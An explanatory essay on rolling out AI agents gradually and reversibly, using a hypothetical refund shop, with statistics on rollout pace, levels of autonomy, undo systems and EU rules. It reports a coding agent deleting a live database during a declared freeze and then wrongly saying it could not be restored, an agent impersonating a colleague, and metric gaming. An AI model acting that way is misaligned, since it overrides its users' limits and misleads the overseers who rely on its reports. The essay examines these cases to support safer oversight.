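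$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p.

The shop therefore needs 30,000 clean decisions to show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 requests. That takes 250 days at 1% exposure, 25 days at 10% and two and a half days at 100%. The same number of customers are exposed to the risk in each case, but a slower rollout gives the shop more time to notice a failure before the agent serves the next thousand customers.

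The test is also hard to pass. An agent that fails on average once in 30,000 requests has a third of the failure rate the shop allows, yet it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 requests. After one failure, the shop would need about 47,400 decisions in total to support the same claim.

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report on driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to do this. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

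Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish before release how often self-driving cars kill people. The time needed depends heavily on the size of the fleet, though. Ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in about 46 days. As in the shop, gathering the evidence in a reasonable time requires a level of exposure that people might not want to allow without that evidence. Less severe harms are easier to bound. Injuries are roughly 70 times as common as deaths, so the same formula gives about 4 million miles for them.

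The rule assumes that the system and its use stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini making this point about the RAND figures. This condition is hard to meet with AI agents. If the supplier changes the model every three weeks, the shop will never finish a 25-day count on one version.

*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) uses a similar bound for how often new kinds of problem turn up, and lists the conditions that make it invalid: the cases change or depend on one another, someone filters which cases the system sees, or people stop reporting failures. Missing reports are a danger for the shop, which seldom learns of wrong refusals.

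### Letting a loss budget set the pace

The shop can also calculate how large each step should be. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) gives an algorithm that makes each step as large as a loss budget allows. The user sets a budget B and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance of losing more than B over the whole rollout. Loss here means how much worse the outcomes are than they would have been under the old policy.

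1. **Divide the tolerance.** Each step t gets its own tolerance Δₜ, and the chance of staying within budget through every step is at least the product of all the (1 − Δₜ). With five equal steps and δ = 5%, each step gets 1.02%.
2. **Estimate both policies.** The algorithm starts with a prior, a bell curve that describes what the user believes about each policy's average outcome. It combines this with the results so far to get a posterior, the updated belief.
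3. **Forecast the total loss.** For any possible next step of m requests, it works out the distribution of the total effect on everyone the candidate will have served by then.
4. **Take the largest safe step.** It picks the largest m, up to half of all requests, for which the chance of exceeding the budget is at most Δₜ. If no m qualifies, the candidate gets no requests.
5. **Run the step, update the estimates and repeat.**

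In step 2, the posterior for the candidate has mean μ₁ and variance s₁²:

$$s_1^2 = \left(\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{M}{\sigma_1^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \mu_1 = s_1^2\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{prior}}}{\tau^2} + \frac{S}{\sigma_1^2}\right)$$

Here μ_prior and τ² are the prior's mean and variance, M is the number of requests the candidate has decided, S is the sum of their outcomes, and σ₁² is the variance of a single outcome. The old policy has a matching posterior, with mean μ₀ and variance s₀². The forecast in step 3 then has mean A and variance V:

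$$A(m) = S + m\mu_1 - (M+m)\mu_0$$

$$V(m) = m^2 s_1^2 + m\sigma_1^2 + (M+m)^2 s_0^2 + (M+m)\sigma_0^2$$

The last term of A estimates the counterfactual, the old policy's results on the same requests, and V includes the uncertainty of that estimate. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, step 4 finds the largest m that satisfies

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-B - A(m)}{\sqrt{V(m)}}\right) \le \Delta_t$$

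This reduces to a quadratic equation, so the calculation takes almost no computing.

Suppose the shop will risk €2,000 with a tolerance of 5% over five daily steps. It knows from long records that staff errors cost an average of €2 a request, with a standard deviation of €8. It cautiously guesses that the agent's errors will cost €3 a request, give or take €1, with the same spread between requests. The algorithm then allows the agent 560 requests on the first day, or 4.7%. The second day's allowance depends on the first day's results.

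| Agent's average cost on day 1 | Updated estimate | Requests allowed on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | €2.10 | 1,825 (15%) |
| €4 | €3.90 | 165 (1.4%) |

After a good first day, exposure roughly triples. After a bad one, the agent has probably used more than half of the budget and gets very few requests.

The guarantee requires that cases don't affect one another, every case gets the policy assigned to it, and the results of each step are known before the next. The basic version also assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve with a constant average. Li and colleagues show that the bell curve assumption matters little when the groups are large. The constant average matters much more because the algorithm uses the harm in earlier steps to predict the harm in the next.

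*Balance Risk and Reward*, the conference version of the paper, confirms this by simulating each of five situations 5,000 times with a tolerance of 5%. When the effect stayed constant, the rollout exceeded its budget in 1.2% to 1.5% of runs, whether outcomes were bell-shaped, yes-or-no or prone to extremes. When the effect got worse at every step, the rollout exceeded its budget in 18.28% of runs. A shop whose agent attracts more fraud each week would face this kind of worsening effect.

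Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-step release at LinkedIn from the averages for each step. When they held back most of the budget for later steps, the algorithm produced roughly the schedule that LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by judgement. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the budget themselves and did not use the algorithm to run a live release.

Uber had tried a simpler loss limit earlier. In 200 simulated rollouts that used real data with an artificial fall in performance, Zhao and colleagues' rule detected the fault after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 for a fixed schedule. It also released a harmless change in 52 hours, compared with 67 for the fixed schedule. The rule and the fixed schedule each exceeded the loss limit in 12% of the faulty rollouts, against a target of 10%, while a faster fixed schedule exceeded it in 22%. Zhao and colleagues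 apply the same limit at every step, whereas Li and colleagues divide one tolerance among all the steps.

No later work appears to extend Li and colleagues' algorithm directly, but several papers address related problems. *Automating Staged Rollout during Software Development with Q learning* (2024) trains a program to trade delivery time against downtime. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) schedules a series of policy updates under one safety budget, and finds that a tiny change in the budget can cause a jump in the best achievable result. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) comes closest to the weakness seen in the 18.28% result. It deals with models that operators retrain because the data have shifted. The shift that prompted the retraining may also have corrupted the new model, and the data may shift again while the old and new models are being compared.

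### Checking every day without false alarms

An ordinary statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop checks the results once. During a rollout, the shop will want to check every day and stop at the first bad sign, but each check is another chance for random variation to trigger a false alarm. If the agent and staff are equally good, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, and twenty raise it to about 25%.

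Anytime-valid tests, also called sequential tests, keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often the shop looks. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the two policies are equal. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching €20. If Eₜ is the gambler's money after t bets, then

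$$P(E_t \ge 20 \text{ at any time } t) \le \frac{1}{20}$$

Suppose the agent and staff each handle half of the requests. If they are equally accurate, each error is equally likely to come from either. The gambler bets that 60% will come from the agent, so the money is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after each agent error and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after each staff error. After 25 agent errors and 15 staff errors, the gambler has €3.36 and the shop carries on. If the split were instead 30 and 10, the gambler would have €25.50 and the shop would stop the rollout.

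*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) develops this kind of test for software errors. The test uses only the group each error came from, so a busy evening that raises errors equally in both groups doesn't cause a false alarm.

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports two cases from Netflix's own releases. One new version of the app made videos slower to start, and a sequential test detected the problem after about 65 seconds. Another version stopped some devices from playing anything, and the test detected that in 11 seconds. Netflix's earlier tests would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two selected successes at a company with enormous traffic. The shop receives only one or two requests in 11 seconds, so it shouldn't expect to detect a problem that quickly.

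Lindon and colleagues compare the whole range of waiting times, not only the average, because a few very long waits can drive people away. The shop has the same reason to look beyond the average loss. Lindon and colleagues also add a rule that stops the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, since a test of two equally good versions could otherwise run indefinitely.

Lindon and colleagues' test lets people check the results at any time, but it needs more data. With 10,000 observations in each group, its margins of error are about twice as wide as those of a test that allows one look, so the same precision takes about four times as much data. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) reduces the extra data needed by adjusting for what is already known about each device. The shop could similarly adjust for the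 size of the claim.

Sequential tests can still raise too many false alarms if the shop counts related cases as independent. Zhao and colleagues found this problem when the same users had repeated sessions, and brought the false-alarm rate back below 5% by estimating the variation between groups of users. Adobe now sells a version of these tests. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, and checked it on thousands of real experiments.

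### Who should go first?

Operators often start with their own staff, volunteers or low-risk cases. This limits harm, since employees forgive mistakes and report them, volunteers have agreed to take part, and a wrong €5 refund costs little. But all three differ from the cases that come later. Employees rarely try to defraud their employer, and volunteers probably like new technology more than most people.

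In the shop's informal trial, the agent got only 4% of easy requests wrong, but its error rate on all requests would have been 17%. It would pass the first stage of a rollout that started with easy requests and required an error rate below 5%. Similarly, 30,000 decisions without a failure on small claims don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate for large ones. Zhao and colleagues warn companies against making the same mistake by testing a feature in a couple of cities and then releasing it in all of them.

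A sensible compromise is to start with the safe group but use it only to find obvious faults. When the shop adds a new kind of request, it should start again with a small random share of those requests and a new count.

Harm to a small group can still go unnoticed in a random sample. Mao and Bojinov describe a change to an advertising system that reduced spending by campaigns with small target audiences, and so cut revenue from that segment. If 1% of the shop's customers write in Welsh, the agent will handle only six of their requests a day at 5% exposure. The shop would have to give such groups a larger share of the test, or wait longer before including them.

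### Harms that appear late or only at full scale

A five-day rollout can finish long before the first serious evidence arrives. If bank disputes take four weeks to arrive, an agent on Uber's example schedule would have decided about 297,000 requests before the shop saw the first disputes from day one. No statistical test can help before then, because the data don't exist yet. The shop has to hold exposure steady for at least four weeks, at a level low enough that it can accept the losses over that time.

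Early signals can shorten the wait. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents an algorithm that learns from past data how partial results relate to an outcome that arrives much later, then uses new partial results to predict that outcome. The shop might use complaints in the first week to predict disputes in the fourth. However, the agent could change that relationship. If it writes friendlier messages, customers may complain less in the first week but still dispute just as many charges later.

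Some harms appear only at high exposure. If the agent passes one request in ten to staff, they receive 12 a day at 1% exposure and 1,200 a day at 100%. A shop that has cut its staff until they can handle only 800 a day would not discover the shortage until exposure passed two-thirds.

*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) covers systems that adapt to the policy in charge, which makes a new recommender's effect at low traffic differ from its effect at full release. It advises including a 50% step and comparing the estimated effects at each exposure level. If the agent's advantage shrinks from three points at 5% to one point at 50%, the shop should expect it to shrink further at full release.

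The comparison can even favour the wrong policy. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) examines tests in which two learning algorithms train on each other's data. For example, an agent that learns from the staff's latest decisions might do well during a trial, then get worse once there are no staff decisions to learn from. The paper uses changes in overall performance as exposure rises to check whether the test favours the right algorithm. For the shop, this means tracking total errors across all requests as well as the gap between the groups.

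### What does waiting cost?

If the agent is better than staff, a slower rollout leaves more customers with worse decisions. Suppose the agent would cut the harmful error rate from 1% to 0.5%, which means 60 fewer errors a day at full exposure. Collecting 30,000 clean decisions at 1% exposure would then result in about 14,850 errors that an immediate full launch would have avoided, compared with 1,350 at 10% exposure.

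Those 30,000 decisions are meant to rule out a failure that occurs more than once in 10,000 requests, or 1.2 times a day at full exposure. Holding the agent at 1% instead of 100% prevents nearly all of those failures but allows about 59 ordinary errors a day. Even if the shop were certain the agent had this fault, waiting would be worthwhile only if each failure did at least 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error. If the chance of the fault is one in ten, that figure rises to 500 times. Leaking a customer list might well do that much harm, but wrongly paying out €40 does not.

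*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the same trade-off to decide how much evidence to require before releasing a model. In its example, a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and initially gives the model a 50% chance of being unsafe. For a harm that occurs once in 100 trials, the regulator needs at least 915 trials without the harm. For one that occurs once in 10,000, the minimum rises to 92,097, which the paper describes as beyond existing practice.

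Based on these figures, the right speed depends on the type of harm. The shop can move through the smallest steps in hours, because crashes and absurd payments show up at once. It can then run an even split for a day or two to measure ordinary errors, if its loss budget allows, and return to a lower exposure while it waits for the bank disputes. For failures too rare to count, restricting what the agent can do would be better than waiting 250 days.

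The last step, to 100%, removes the comparison group just when late and large-scale harms are most likely to appear. The shop could instead leave a random 5% of requests with staff for a few months. If the agent halves harmful errors, this would result in about three extra harmful errors a day.

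## How can autonomy be granted so that it can be taken back?

To take autonomy back from a failing agent, the shop has to withdraw the agent's authority and undo or repair its wrong decisions. Even if a switch stops the agent within a second, hundreds of bad payments may already be in strangers' accounts. A complete record of those payments doesn't help much if nobody can take the payment tool away from the agent.

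### The loss before reversal

The shop's earlier ceiling on losses assumed that every request went wrong at the largest possible cost. The loss it should expect from a particular fault also depends on the error rate:

$$L = r \times e \times q \times c \times (t_d + t_r)$$

As before, r is the number of requests an hour and e is the exposure. q is the share of decisions that the agent gets wrong and staff would have got right, and c is the average cost of one such error. The shop takes t_d hours to detect the fault and t_r hours to return the requests to staff.

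Suppose an update makes the agent get 10% of requests wrong, at a cost of €50 each (a €40 refund and €10 of staff time). The shop needs six hours to notice the errors and one hour to switch back. With 500 requests an hour and 5% exposure, it loses 500 × 0.05 × 0.10 × €50 × 7, or €875. At full exposure it loses €17,500. Halving the seven hours would save as much as halving the exposure, without slowing the rollout.

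Detection time may depend on exposure. Suppose spot checks raise an alarm at the 15th error. At 5% exposure the agent makes 2.5 errors an hour, so the alarm takes six hours. At full exposure it makes 50 an hour, so the alarm takes 18 minutes. The errors before the alarm cost €750 in both cases, and the total at full exposure is €3,250 instead of €17,500. The total would be €17,500 if the shop learned of errors from a report that arrives at a fixed time, however many errors there are.

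If the only evidence of an error is a bank dispute four weeks later, the agent loses €84,000 at 5% exposure before anyone knows. A fast off-switch barely reduces that loss. For errors like this, the shop has to limit what the agent can do or keep its actions reversible for longer.

### Five levels of authority

Authority comes in degrees, so the shop can take back some of it without switching the agent off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

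| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does | How staff can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Summarises a complaint or checks a parcel when asked | Staff already make every decision |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work on a request with staff | Take over any part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks staff for advice | Pause it and ask for changes |
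| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks before a consequential step | Approve or reject that step |
| 5 | Observer | Decides everything, while staff read the logs | Use an emergency off-switch |

They argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its capability doesn't determine that level. For example, developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each payment, or let a simple one run unsupervised on simple work. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to act, including through tools. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all night.

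Both distinctions are useful to the shop, because it can reduce either one. But a single level for the whole agent is too coarse. The shop might put the agent at level 5 for looking up parcels, level 4 for payments and level 1 for refusals. If payments go wrong, it can lower the level for payments and keep the lookups. If the agent is simply at level 5 for everything, the shop can only stop everything, and staff may hesitate to do so.

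At Level 4, approvers may stop reading what they approve, a weakness that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has approved 500 sound payments in a row will probably not study the next one closely. The approval step then adds delay without much protection, although a person still formally controls every payment.

One proposal is for an outside body to certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it passed enough tasks. This measures how much help an agent needs, which isn't quite the same as how its developers have chosen to run it. An agent could finish every task alone and still take actions that somebody should have checked. The renewal rule seems more useful. A certificate would lapse when the agent's model, tools or surroundings changed, and the developer would have to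 apply again.

### Promotion and demotion

GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated workflows that use AI agents, recommends raising autonomy in four steps. At first, a workflow only writes reports. In the "staged" step, it prepares the exact changes it would make, and people preview them. In "shadow evaluation", it makes real changes, but to a disposable copy. Finally, it changes the live project.

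GitHub's shadow evaluation goes further than shadow mode as most engineers use the term, because the agent's changes take effect somewhere. It tests how those changes are carried out, such as whether two workflows writing at the same moment create duplicates, while the staged step tests the agent's judgement. The refund agent would need both tests, since it could choose the right refund and still pay it twice.

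The guide also advises saving each prediction when the workflow makes it and recording who later corrected it. If one of the agent's refunds is reversed, a reversal by another program is much weaker evidence of a mistake than one by an experienced member of staff. But the guide sets no numerical standard for increasing the agent's autonomy and has no rule for reducing it.

The shop therefore has to write its own rules. It can be quick to demote the agent, because a needless demotion only means that staff handle 600 extra requests for a day. Suppose the agent usually makes harmful errors on 1% of its 600 daily requests, or about six a day, and the shop can see them the same day. A rule that demotes the agent after 12 harmful errors in one day would cause a needless demotion about once every 50 days. If the error rate tripled, the rule would catch the change on the first day about 95% of the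 time. Promotion needs far more evidence, such as the thousands of error-free decisions required under the rule of three.

Some events should trigger a demotion without any counting, such as an attempt to pay more than the cap, a new version of the model, or a loss of signal from the monitoring system. Suppose monitoring fails on a Friday evening, the agent develops the 10% fault, and nobody notices for 60 hours. At 5% exposure, the shop would lose €7,500. If the agent's permission to pay expired every hour unless a working monitor renewed it, the loss would be about €125. Software engineers call such an expiring permission a lease.

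### A gate that measures agreement

Mairittha, Phorncharoenmusikul and Worapradidth (2025), in *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)*, propose a numerical gate for promotion. They want to expose companies that sell "AI" products in which hidden workers do most of the work. Their coefficient is the share of decisions that the AI makes alone:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{decisions made by the AI alone}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

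A system must pass an offline test and a shadow test before release, with a suggested target of 0.8 for α in each. In the offline test, α is the share of decisions in which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In the shadow test, the AI and a person decide the same cases separately, and every disagreement counts as a case that required a human. A system that fails either test goes back to the engineers.

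They applied it to one product. The old version had an α of 0.38. The new version started at 0.45 and passed at 0.85 after three rounds of re-engineering. They don't identify the product or report how many decisions they counted, so this shows little beyond the procedure's ability to block a release.

For the shop, the larger problem is that an agent can agree with staff and still be wrong. Suppose staff get 11% of pay-or-refuse decisions wrong. An agent that agrees with them 85% of the time passes the gate, but its own error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 26%. If staff are right in every disagreement, the agent shares all their errors and adds 15 points of its own, which makes 26%. The rate falls to 4% if all the staff's errors are among the disagreements, because the agent is then right in 11 of those 15 points.

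The coefficient can also rank a worse agent above a better one. If staff were wrong in a quarter of cases, a perfect agent would score 0.75 and fail, while an agent that copied every mistake would score 1. The coefficient was meant to show whether a product depends on hidden labour, and it may be reasonable for that. Using it as evidence for giving an agent more power also requires reviewing who was right when the agent and staff disagreed.

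After release, Mairittha and colleagues keep monitoring α and retrain the model if the coefficient stays below the target. The system keeps its authority during retraining, so this isn't a demotion. A falling α may even be a good sign, because α goes down when staff start to check the agent's work more carefully and overrule it more often. It goes up if they stop checking.

Companies seem to have become warier of promoting agents on automated tests alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

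The 56% includes respondents who only intended to allow such changes. Only 32% already allowed them, and only for certain low-risk agents or changes. August's survey had 140 respondents, and both surveys relied on volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, with different people answering each time. More of August's respondents had the final say on AI purchases (53%, up from 44%), but the share also fell among people with that authority, from 88% to 61%. So the two sets of respondents did answer differently, but a 19-point fall in one month is hard to believe for companies in general.

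Of respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said at least one AI agent or feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. This result comes only from the August survey, but it may matter more to anyone writing promotion rules.

### Which actions can the shop undo?

The shop can undo an action if it can restore exactly what was there before. It can repair an action if a further step makes up for the harm, and any other action is final.

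| Action | Without preparation | What the shop can prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Change an order's status | Undoable, if the old value is on record | Log the old value each time |
| Delete a customer's account | Final | Hide the account and erase it 30 days later |
| Pay €38 | Repairable in theory, but the shop seldom gets the money back | Hold the payment for some hours |
| Refuse an honest customer | Repairable by paying later, if the shop finds out | Offer an appeal to a person |
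| Email the customer list to a stranger | Final | Never give the agent that permission |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies agents' actions in a similar way and adds a class for actions that change nothing and so need no undoing, such as looking up an order. It treats the reversibility of a task as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the agent starts. That is a good starting point, but reversibility can change over time. The shop can cancel a payment while the bank is still holding it, but an hour later it may have to ask the recipient to return the money.

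A snapshot is a copy of the whole system at one moment. Restoring it is simple, but it erases everything that happened since. If the shop restores its order records to their state seven hours ago, it loses 3,500 requests to correct the 175 that the agent handled at 5% exposure. A log of each action, with the old value of whatever it changed, lets the shop reverse only the agent's work. Even then, staff may already have acted on one of the agent's entries.

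IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a commercial version of snapshots. In August 2025 the security company Rubrik released a "rewind" feature that reverses agents' changes to files, databases and code. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi told the outlet that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

With soft deletion, the software marks a record as deleted and hides it, but removes it permanently only after a waiting period, so the deletion can be undone until then. Delayed execution gives payments a similar waiting period. If the shop holds each payment for h hours, it can cancel all the payments still waiting when it finds the fault. The time in the loss formula then falls from t_d + t_r to t_d + t_r − h, or to zero if the hold is longer than t_d + t_r. A four-hour hold reduces the €875 loss to €375, and a seven-hour hold reduces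 it to zero.

Honest customers also have to wait, although a four-hour hold would be quicker than the six hours they used to wait for staff. A hold helps only if the shop can spot errors by looking at the decisions. If it learns of fraud from what happens after the money arrives, holding the payment delays that evidence by the same amount of time.

For work that consists of several steps, database engineers use compensating transactions. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described them in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about jobs that take so long that locking all the records involved would block everybody else. They split a job into steps T₁ to Tₙ and give each step a compensating step C that makes up for it. The system then guarantees one of two histories:

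$$T_1\,T_2\cdots T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1\cdots T_j\,C_j\cdots C_1$$

Suppose the agent cancels a replacement mug, marks the order as refunded and then tries to pay the customer. If the payment fails, the system removes the mark and then orders the mug again. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. This doesn't always restore the original state, since another customer may have bought the last mug in the meantime. The shop should therefore put actions that can't be undone at the end. For example, it should send a message promising the money only after the payment has succeeded.

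### The agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and described the events in posts on X. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission.

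Afterwards the agent's messages stated that nobody could restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had the credentials to delete records. Masad's remedy addresses that access directly. The recovery worked because the backups were outside the agent's control and Lemkin did not rely on the agent's account of what was possible. An agent that has just failed is not a reliable source on whether its actions can be reversed.

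### Undo systems built for agents

Researchers had already proposed general undo systems for language-model agents. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people find it easier to check the result of an action than the code that will perform it. Its system therefore lets the agent act first, and the user then keeps or reverses the result.

GoEX offers two kinds of undo. In the weaker kind, a language model writes the reverse of each action, such as a command to delete a message it has just sent. For databases and files, the system can first test the action and its reverse in an isolated container. For online services, it records whether each reversal worked, for use next time. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, and that the model may "be wrong at most once".

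The stronger kind doesn't depend on the model. For databases, GoEX holds a change open until the user confirms or cancels it, so other users may have to wait. For files, it uses Git, a program that stores earlier versions. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX limits the agent's access instead.

*GoEX* describes a design but reports no measurements of how often its undo works. Its main argument holds for a misplaced file, where the user can see the mistake at once. The argument is weaker for refunds, because a payment to a fraudster looks like a payment to an honest customer until evidence of the fraud arrives weeks later.

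Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of undo in *STRATUS*. Their agents repair faults in cloud computing systems. Before each attempt, their system records the current state, and the repair agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the faults are worse afterwards, a separate component undoes the commands in reverse order. The system refuses any command that has no known way to be undone, or replaces it with a safer one. For example, a deletion becomes a move to a backup volume.

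They tested it on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud systems, using the model GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 of 13 |

Extra attempts without undo hardly helped, because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next one. Undo is usually a safety measure, but here it also made the agent better at repairs. Thirteen problems is a small sample, though, and repairs took 812 seconds on average, compared with 223 for the best rival agent. The agent solved half of a second set of 18 problems, but many of those faults vanished when it restarted the failing part, which Chen and colleagues warn may not happen in reality.

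They also prove that no completed attempt leaves the system worse than before. The proof assumes that every undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. "Worse" is measured by a score that combines alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity, so an action that cleared the alerts but damaged something outside the score would count as an improvement. Similarly, a refund agent judged by the length of the queue could improve its score by approving every refund.

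Evidence from live systems is more limited. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds several such agents in production use, one of which had an agent-induced error rate of 7.1% after more than a year. It cautions that every production report comes from the operator that built the agent, and that nobody has independently repeated the results.

### Why restoring the agent isn't enough

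Many agent programs let a user return the agent to an earlier checkpoint and try again. This restores the agent's memory but doesn't reverse a payment it has made, and the agent may then pay again. Banks normally catch repeated payments by their reference number. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a restored language model may generate a new reference, so the bank treats the second transfer as separate. Its survey of 12 major agent frameworks found none that ensures each outside action happens exactly once.

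The shop can prevent this by having the payment system, rather than the agent, build the reference from the order number and the item. A second refund for the same mug will then have the same reference as the first, so the system can reject it whatever the agent does.

If a rollback restores the outside world but not the agent's memory, the agent may carry on as though its undone actions were still in effect. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both together and keeps notes on the abandoned attempt so that the agent doesn't repeat it.

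Even a perfect restoration may bring back the cause of the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 35 of them, restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI model classified the runs and marked only 38 of its records as high-confidence.

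Their results also suggest that detecting errors is less of a bottleneck than acting on them. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of runs, something flagged a problem but no response removed the faulty information or plan. In the loss formula, t_d continues until a person or system acts on the evidence, even if something flagged the problem earlier.

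In a simulated company, an agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent 81 more turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

Few systems in the research literature can undo their effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in 27 of 435 works. Some of those systems can only correct a stored fact or reverse an unfinished task, and fewer still can undo a completed payment or deletion. Rollback also failed in about a fifth of attempts with Qin and colleagues' simulated robot arm. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed safety design for agents, recommends saving the state before any destructive action and requiring a person's approval for outside actions that nobody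 can reverse. That division seems right given the evidence so far. The shop can rely on undo instead of approval inside its own systems, but not yet for money and messages that leave them.

### Can people still take over?

Withdrawing an agent's authority only works if people or other systems can take over its work. Suppose the shop receives 12,000 requests a day, its old rules can settle half of them, and it has cut its staff until they can handle only 800. If the shop then switches the agent off, 5,200 requests a day will go unanswered. After a few days, managers may well turn the agent back on while it is still faulty.

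The remaining staff may also be out of practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with AI and others without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

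Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the result is worrying if AI caused the fall.

The study can't establish that using AI eroded the doctors' skill, because anything else that changed between the two periods it compared could have contributed. The centres were busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, counting those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. Three months is a short time to lose a skill, so the 19 doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off and could soon recover. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to work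 without AI throughout, then compare both groups working without it.

It seems sensible for the shop to assume that the risk is real, because guarding against it takes little effort. The shop could permanently leave staff the random 5% of requests that serves as its comparison group, which would keep them in practice on ordinary cases. Staff who handle only unusual cases, a common division of labour that Mairittha and colleagues also favour, may be slow and error-prone when the ordinary ones come back. To avoid guessing t_r in the loss formula, the shop could also switch the agent off without warning for an hour at a time and measure how long the staff take and how many decisions they get wrong.

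### What European law requires

Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a provider testing an AI system to make sure that people can reverse and disregard its outputs. The provider also needs a procedure for promptly recalling the system if the test ends after a serious incident. Authorities may inspect a test unannounced. The test plan needs their approval, but it counts as approved if they don't answer within 30 days, unless national law rules out tacit approval.

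The reversibility rule applies to the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions", with no mention of their consequences. If an AI system rejects a job applicant during a test, the employer can reverse the decision while the job is still open. Once somebody else has started work, reversing the decision doesn't help the applicant. Since the Act requires that decisions can be "effectively" reversed, the safest reading is that the employer should delay the appointment until a person has checked the rejections.

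The amendments that widened Article 60 entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in regulated products. For now, a provider may face stricter rules under the Act when it tests a high-risk system than when it puts one on the market.

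The European Union also added Article 60a, which lets member states allow tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and trains. National rules for these tests must include most of Article 60's conditions, but not the one on reversibility. The reason may be practical, since a car's decision to brake can't be reversed once the car has braked. States must still ensure a high level of protection and could add the reversibility requirement themselves.

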